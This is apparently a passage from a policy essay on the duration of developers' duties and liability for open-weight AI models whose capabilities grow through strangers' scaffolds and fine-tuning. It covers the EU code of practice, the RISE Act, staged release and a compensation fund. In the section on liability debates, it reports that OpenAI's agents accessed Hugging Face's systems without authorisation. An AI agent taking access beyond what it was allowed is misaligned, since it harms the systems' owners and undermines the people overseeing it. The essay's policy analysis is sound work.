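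Compute-equivalent gain expresses the effect of scaffolds and fine-tuning as training compute, the unit that the AI Act already uses. A regulator could multiply M's training compute by its gain. The result, 3 × 10²⁴ × 20 = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, is six times the Act's threshold. No law does this, and it would probably work badly. A gain of only 3.4 would take M over the threshold, and typical gains in the 2023 survey were between 5 and 30, so many fairly small models would cross it soon after release. Gains are also hard to measure without a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. And a developer could make the gain from any enhancement look small by choosing a test on which extra training compute raises scores quickly.

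The EU code exempts a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. Using the gap to a public baseline makes sense here because a thief would gain little. As a general trigger for obligations, the gap has the same problems as the replaceability argument, and a developer can distort it by giving the public model a better scaffold.

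The test score is probably the best trigger of the four. A training compute threshold could still exempt very small models from testing, and the gap could determine how often to test an old model.

### Who tests, and when testing stops

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to get a low score. If the weights are open, anyone can download M, run it in a new scaffold and publish the result without the developer's permission, so outsiders are likely to catch a careless or dishonest score if enough of them care about M. They may not care about an obscure model, which is a reason to have a public body test a sample of old models.

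A date, an event or a score can trigger a developer's obligations. A yearly test is easy to enforce, but it could miss a dangerous scaffold for almost twelve months. A duty to test after an important new scaffold appears is faster, but somebody has to notice the scaffold and decide it is important. The two work better together, with the score determining what the developer has to do next.

The hardest choice is when the duty should end. A fixed end date would bring back the problem that tying the duty to capability was supposed to solve. If the duty ended when the developer stopped offering the model, the developer could escape it by deleting a web page. A more cautious rule could reduce testing to once every few years after M had stayed far behind other free models for some time, and restore yearly tests if an investigator linked M to an attack. The developer would then spend less on testing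 as M became less important, and no one would have to declare M permanently harmless.

### The EU code of practice

The closest existing rule is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", such as those that might enable large-scale cyberattacks.

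A company that signs the code must report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. In the report, the company must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

This last requirement would suit old weights well. In January 2027, M's developer could have written that its explanation held only as long as no public scaffold took M above 50 percent. The stranger's work would then have exceeded a limit the developer had set.

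A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The table lists the code's examples and ways each could arise for an open-weight model.

| Ground for an update | Possible case for an open-weight model |
| --- | --- |
| A condition listed in the report has come about | A public scaffold takes the model over a stated score |
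| Capabilities have changed, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more computing during use | People fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools |
| People use the model differently or build it into different systems | Somebody turns a coding assistant into an automatic attacker |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Harm A |
| Evaluation methods have improved, or the old assessment looks inaccurate | Better elicitation shows that the first test missed an ability |

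New tools and better elicitation therefore both count. It is less clear whether changes made by a stranger count too. The code sets a special deadline for updates caused by a "deliberate change to a model", which suggests that other updates need not follow from anything the company did. It also defines a model's use to include use by other people. A developer could reply that the stranger's fine-tuned version is a different model with a different provider. But light fine-tuning is far below the Commission's one-third guideline, so on that reading nobody would have to report on the new version. Counting strangers' changes fits the code's purpose better.

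Several deadlines apply:

- If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version.
- If it learns of another reason for an update, it must act within "a reasonable amount of time".
- For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months.

The six-month rule has exceptions for a model whose capabilities have not changed, for a company that will release a more capable model within a month, and for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. A developer of open weights probably cannot claim the first exception just because its file is unchanged, since the code treats access to new tools as a way capabilities change.

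The restriction to a company's most capable models matters more. If M's developer publishes a better model in 2028, M drops out of the six-monthly reports, even if M becomes dangerous two years later. The developer would still have to update its report if it learned about the stranger's scaffold. But apart from its general duty to keep monitoring, nothing would require it to review M at regular intervals.

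For an update, the company has to assess the model again, using methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it. The code's examples include scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. The safety margin must also allow for capability gains after the assessment and for abilities the tests may have missed. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how large the margin should be, so a company still has to choose one based on the same thin evidence as M's developer.

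Open-weight models get no general exemption from these duties. The code's separate documentation chapter exempts some free and open-source models, but not those with systemic risk (*Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, Zacherl, 2025). Some duties change once anyone can download the weights. The company no longer has to protect them from theft, and its monitoring can include watching software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse.

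The code defines monitoring after release as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This works for a hosted model, because nobody outside the company can use it afterwards. It is a serious weakness for open weights, because the definition does not settle whether a model is retired when its developer stops distributing it or only when everyone does. M's developer could take down its own download page in 2029 and argue that it had retired M, while other sites went on distributing copies. If M instead stays on the market while anyone supplies it, the duty would last indefinitely.

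If the new assessment shows that the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The developer of M could do this only with its own copies.

The safety chapter probably would not apply to M anyway, since M's training compute is below the AI Act's threshold. Its capabilities in 2030 would not clearly bring it in either, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By then, other free models would be 25 points ahead of M. The code therefore tracks growth in a leading model's capabilities better than growth in an old model's.

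Suppose instead that M had taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an invented figure above the threshold, and that its developer had signed the code. The stranger posts the scaffold in May 2030, and the developer finds it that month. The developer would have to reassess M and give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving that report. After harm A, the developer would have to file an initial incident report within five days of learning that M had been involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline would be two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

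The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules behind the code since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Within weeks it had asked some companies how they were complying, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the code's requirement to make particular people inside a company responsible for managing risk. It doesn't cover the rules on updates, but it could still help with old models, because M is less likely to be forgotten if managing its risks is part of somebody's job in 2030.

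### Conditional protection under the RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which would link a developer's protection from civil liability to what the developer has disclosed. The protection would cover an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

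To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before the product came into use. The model card describes the training data, test results, limits and safeguards, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer would also have to keep both up to date and tell professionals about known weaknesses. It would still be liable for reckless or wilful misconduct.

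The bill sets no end date for either the protection or the duty to update documents. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". If it missed that deadline, it would lose protection only for harm that the missing update caused after the deadline.

Suppose M's developer discovers on 1 June 2030 that M recommends dangerous drug doses when doctors use it with a popular new scaffold. The developer has until 1 July to update the documents. If it does nothing, it keeps its protection for harm to a patient on 10 June but loses it for harm on 10 July that an update would have prevented.

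This sensibly ties a penalty to a failure to speak up. But the 30 days start when the developer discovers the problem, so a developer that stops testing M may never have to update anything. A better rule would start the 30 days when a reasonable developer would have discovered the problem, and would require some testing.

The bill would do nothing about harms A and B, because the attackers are not professionals serving clients and M's success at breaking into a network is hardly an "error" in the bill's sense. The bill has also made little progress. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a science-policy news site, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

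### Liability debates in Washington and Brussels

Debate in autumn 2026 was mainly about whether developers should pay for harm, and much less about how long they should remain liable. In July, OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, summed up the case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules conflicts with the position of the White House and much of his party.

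Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Hugging Face case is simpler than M's because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, and the harm came quickly. A rule written with that case in mind could be hard to apply to a developer whose model a stranger modified three years after release.

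*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that another group of senators was considering a duty of care, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty could follow a model's capabilities if the secretary could ask about a model released years ago and the steps considered reasonable depended on what people could now do with it.

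In the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called in October for a new AI liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. That would close a gap in the coverage of companies' internal experiments, but it would not determine how long published weights stay covered.

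Stanciuc also mentions a liability framework, suggested by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Unlike the other ideas in these debates, it would cover developers based on what their models can do. It presumably wouldn't cover M's developer in January 2027. It would need a further rule for 2030, when M can do much more but only with a stranger's help.

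### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer tests a model's capabilities before giving up control of it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening models in tiers, widening access only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. The EU code lists a similar measure, in which a company at first limits access to vetted users and does not publish the weights.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. They recommend full release for models in the green zone, restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, and no release in the red zone until another evaluation. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. After the security partners' tests, it opened a hosted service, and it published the weights later.

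These proposals concern how to release a model rather than how long its developer should be responsible for it. They are relevant to how long responsibility lasts because some capability growth happens while the developer can still respond. If Alibaba had waited two years to publish Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it might have seen some of the later rise in the model's coding scores before release.

A hosted trial would probably have missed most of the gain, though, because much of it came from fine-tuning by people who had the weights. Such a trial mainly reveals what people can do with prompts and scaffolds, unless the company also gives the weights to a group of trusted testers. M also did not cross the concern line until about three years after release, so even a two-year trial might not have caught it. Meanwhile, honest users would lose two years of access to a model that may be out of date by the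 time they get it.

Staged release therefore reduces the need for later duties without replacing them. Tse and colleagues accept that hosting sites, defenders and others have to deal with the risk if a published model later moves into the red zone. They leave open who should answer for harmful changes made after release.

### Five designs applied to M

The table compares five possible rules. Only the ten-year term is existing law. The other four are hypothetical, though each borrows from a real rule or proposal. Under every rule, a claim for compensation from the developer requires proof that M was defective at release.

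All details in this comparison are invented. The comparison uses the revised version of M from 1 September 2029 and assumes another free model overtakes M in 2028. Under the re-testing rule, the developer tests M every January for as long as the rule applies. Under the fund, the developer is liable for five years and pays a levy when it releases M.

| Design | Harm A, June 2031 | Harm B, March 2038 | Main weakness |
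| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ten-year term | Claim against the developer | No claim, because the term ended in January 2037 | The end date has no connection with M's danger |
| Ten-year term restarted by each official version | Claim against the developer | Claim only if the attacker used the 2029 version | Developers may avoid publishing safer versions |
| Duties until a public baseline overtakes M | Nothing owed after 2028 | Nothing owed | The duties end before M becomes dangerous |
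| Yearly re-testing with a duty to warn | A warning about five months before the attack, but no compensation for growth alone | Repeated warnings, but no compensation for growth alone | Most victims get no money |
| Five years of liability, then an industry fund | Claim against the developer | Claim against the fund | It is hard to set a fair levy |

Restarting the term with each official version makes some sense, because a developer that keeps promoting M should not benefit from a term that began in 2027. But it could deter the developer from fixing M, since publishing a corrected version in 2029 would extend its possible liability by more than two and a half years, while doing nothing would not extend it. Lawmakers could avoid this by restarting the term only for versions that add capabilities, though a developer and a victim would often disagree about whether a particular update added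 any.

The public baseline gives the strangest result, because M's developer has duties only while M is ahead of other free models, which is when M is fairly harmless and the duties matter least. Starting the duties when M crosses the concern line would not help, because another model scores 80 percent by then and the duties would end at once. A baseline works for deciding which models deserve the most attention, but using it to decide when duties end would free M's developer from them before anything had gone wrong.

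Yearly re-testing responds to actual growth in a model's capabilities. If the scaffold was public, a test in January 2031 would detect the stranger's improvement even if nobody had reported it to the developer. If a new scaffold also triggered a test, the developer could warn people in June 2030, a year before harm A. As with other warnings after a sale, many people at risk would not receive the warning or act on it.

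The fund is the only design that reliably gives the victim of harm B a way to claim compensation, because it would still exist if the developer had dissolved. The United States uses a similar fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to pay for some vaccine injuries. A levy on open weights would have to apply when the developer releases the model, because people copy the weights for free and the copies are harder to count and tax than vaccine doses.

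Such a levy could be large. In the earlier invented case, the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year in years 6 to 15. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the fund would need about $22.8 million on release day to cover M's expected harm in those years. Ordinary liability for those years would cost the developer only $13.9 million in expectation, because the developer may not survive to pay. If the release was worth $18 million to the developer, a levy of the full $22.8 million would prevent it.

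The fund could instead divide the cost equally. If M were the only risky model among fifty releases, each developer would pay about $456,000. But M's developer would then have almost no financial reason to make M safer than the others, at least after the first five years. A levy based on test results at release would preserve some of that incentive, but it would miss models that scored low at first and improved quickly.

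Foreign developers might refuse to pay into the fund. Compensating people harmed by their models would then leave the developers who do pay to cover the cost, but excluding those people would defeat part of the fund's purpose.

### Strangers' inventions and retroactive duties

M's developer could fairly complain that a capability trigger makes its obligations depend on what strangers do. It made its decisions by January 2027, yet its duties grow when someone else invents a scaffold in 2030 that makes M more capable. The developer could not have known whether or when this would happen, and it can no longer reverse the release.

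If the trigger increased what the developer owed in compensation, much of this complaint would be right. Suppose two developers publish similar models after equally careful tests, and the stranger happens to work on only one of the models. Its developer would owe millions and the other would owe nothing. Liability always involves some luck, since a careless driver who hits someone pays far more than an equally careless driver who doesn't. But M's developer, unlike either driver, may not have been careless.

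The complaint is weaker if the trigger leads only to testing and warning. The developer would do both in 2030, with what it knows then, and failing to do them would be a fault in 2030, so the judgment about the release would not change. If the duty was already law in January 2027, it would not be retroactive in the ordinary sense either, because the developer would know that the duty existed and would be unsure only about when it would apply. The EU code already works partly this way, because better evaluation methods can require a signatory to update its report, even if someone else developed those methods.

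The cost would also be fairly predictable. If each test cost $100,000, an invented figure, eleven tests from January 2028 to January 2038 would cost $1.1 million, which the developer could budget for before release. The $200,000 for a warning would be extra. By comparison, the developer's expected cost from 15 years of liability was $17.4 million, with a small chance of a $1 billion bill.

A duty to keep testing released weights depends on limiting what counts as an adequate test. There may be thousands of public scaffolds by 2030, and no company could try them all. A public institute could publish a short list each year of the most important scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, and a developer that properly tested its weights with them would have met its duty. The list might miss an unusual scaffold, so credible reports of misuse should also trigger a test.

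Developers would still worry that the results could be used against them in court. A victim could present the 55 percent score from 2030 as evidence that M was defective in 2027, and the developer could then owe compensation after all. The EU code addresses a similar worry by stating that an incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Lawmakers could apply that principle to later tests. A score from 2030 would then be evidence of what the developer knew in 2030, and a victim who wanted to prove a defect at release would need an experiment that used only the techniques available in January 2027.

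Limiting the trigger leaves some victims without compensation from the developer. The victim of harm A, for example, gets nothing if the developer was careful in 2027 and gave a proper warning in 2030, even though M caused the damage. A fund could compensate victims without finding the developer at fault, so it would fit better with a testing duty than with a longer period of liability.

Because the weights are public, an institute could do the testing instead of the developer. It could run the same new scaffold on dozens of old models in one batch, probably for less than the companies would spend testing them separately. Developers could pay for this with a fee at release. M would then still be tested in January 2038, two months before harm B, even if the company that trained it had closed years earlier.
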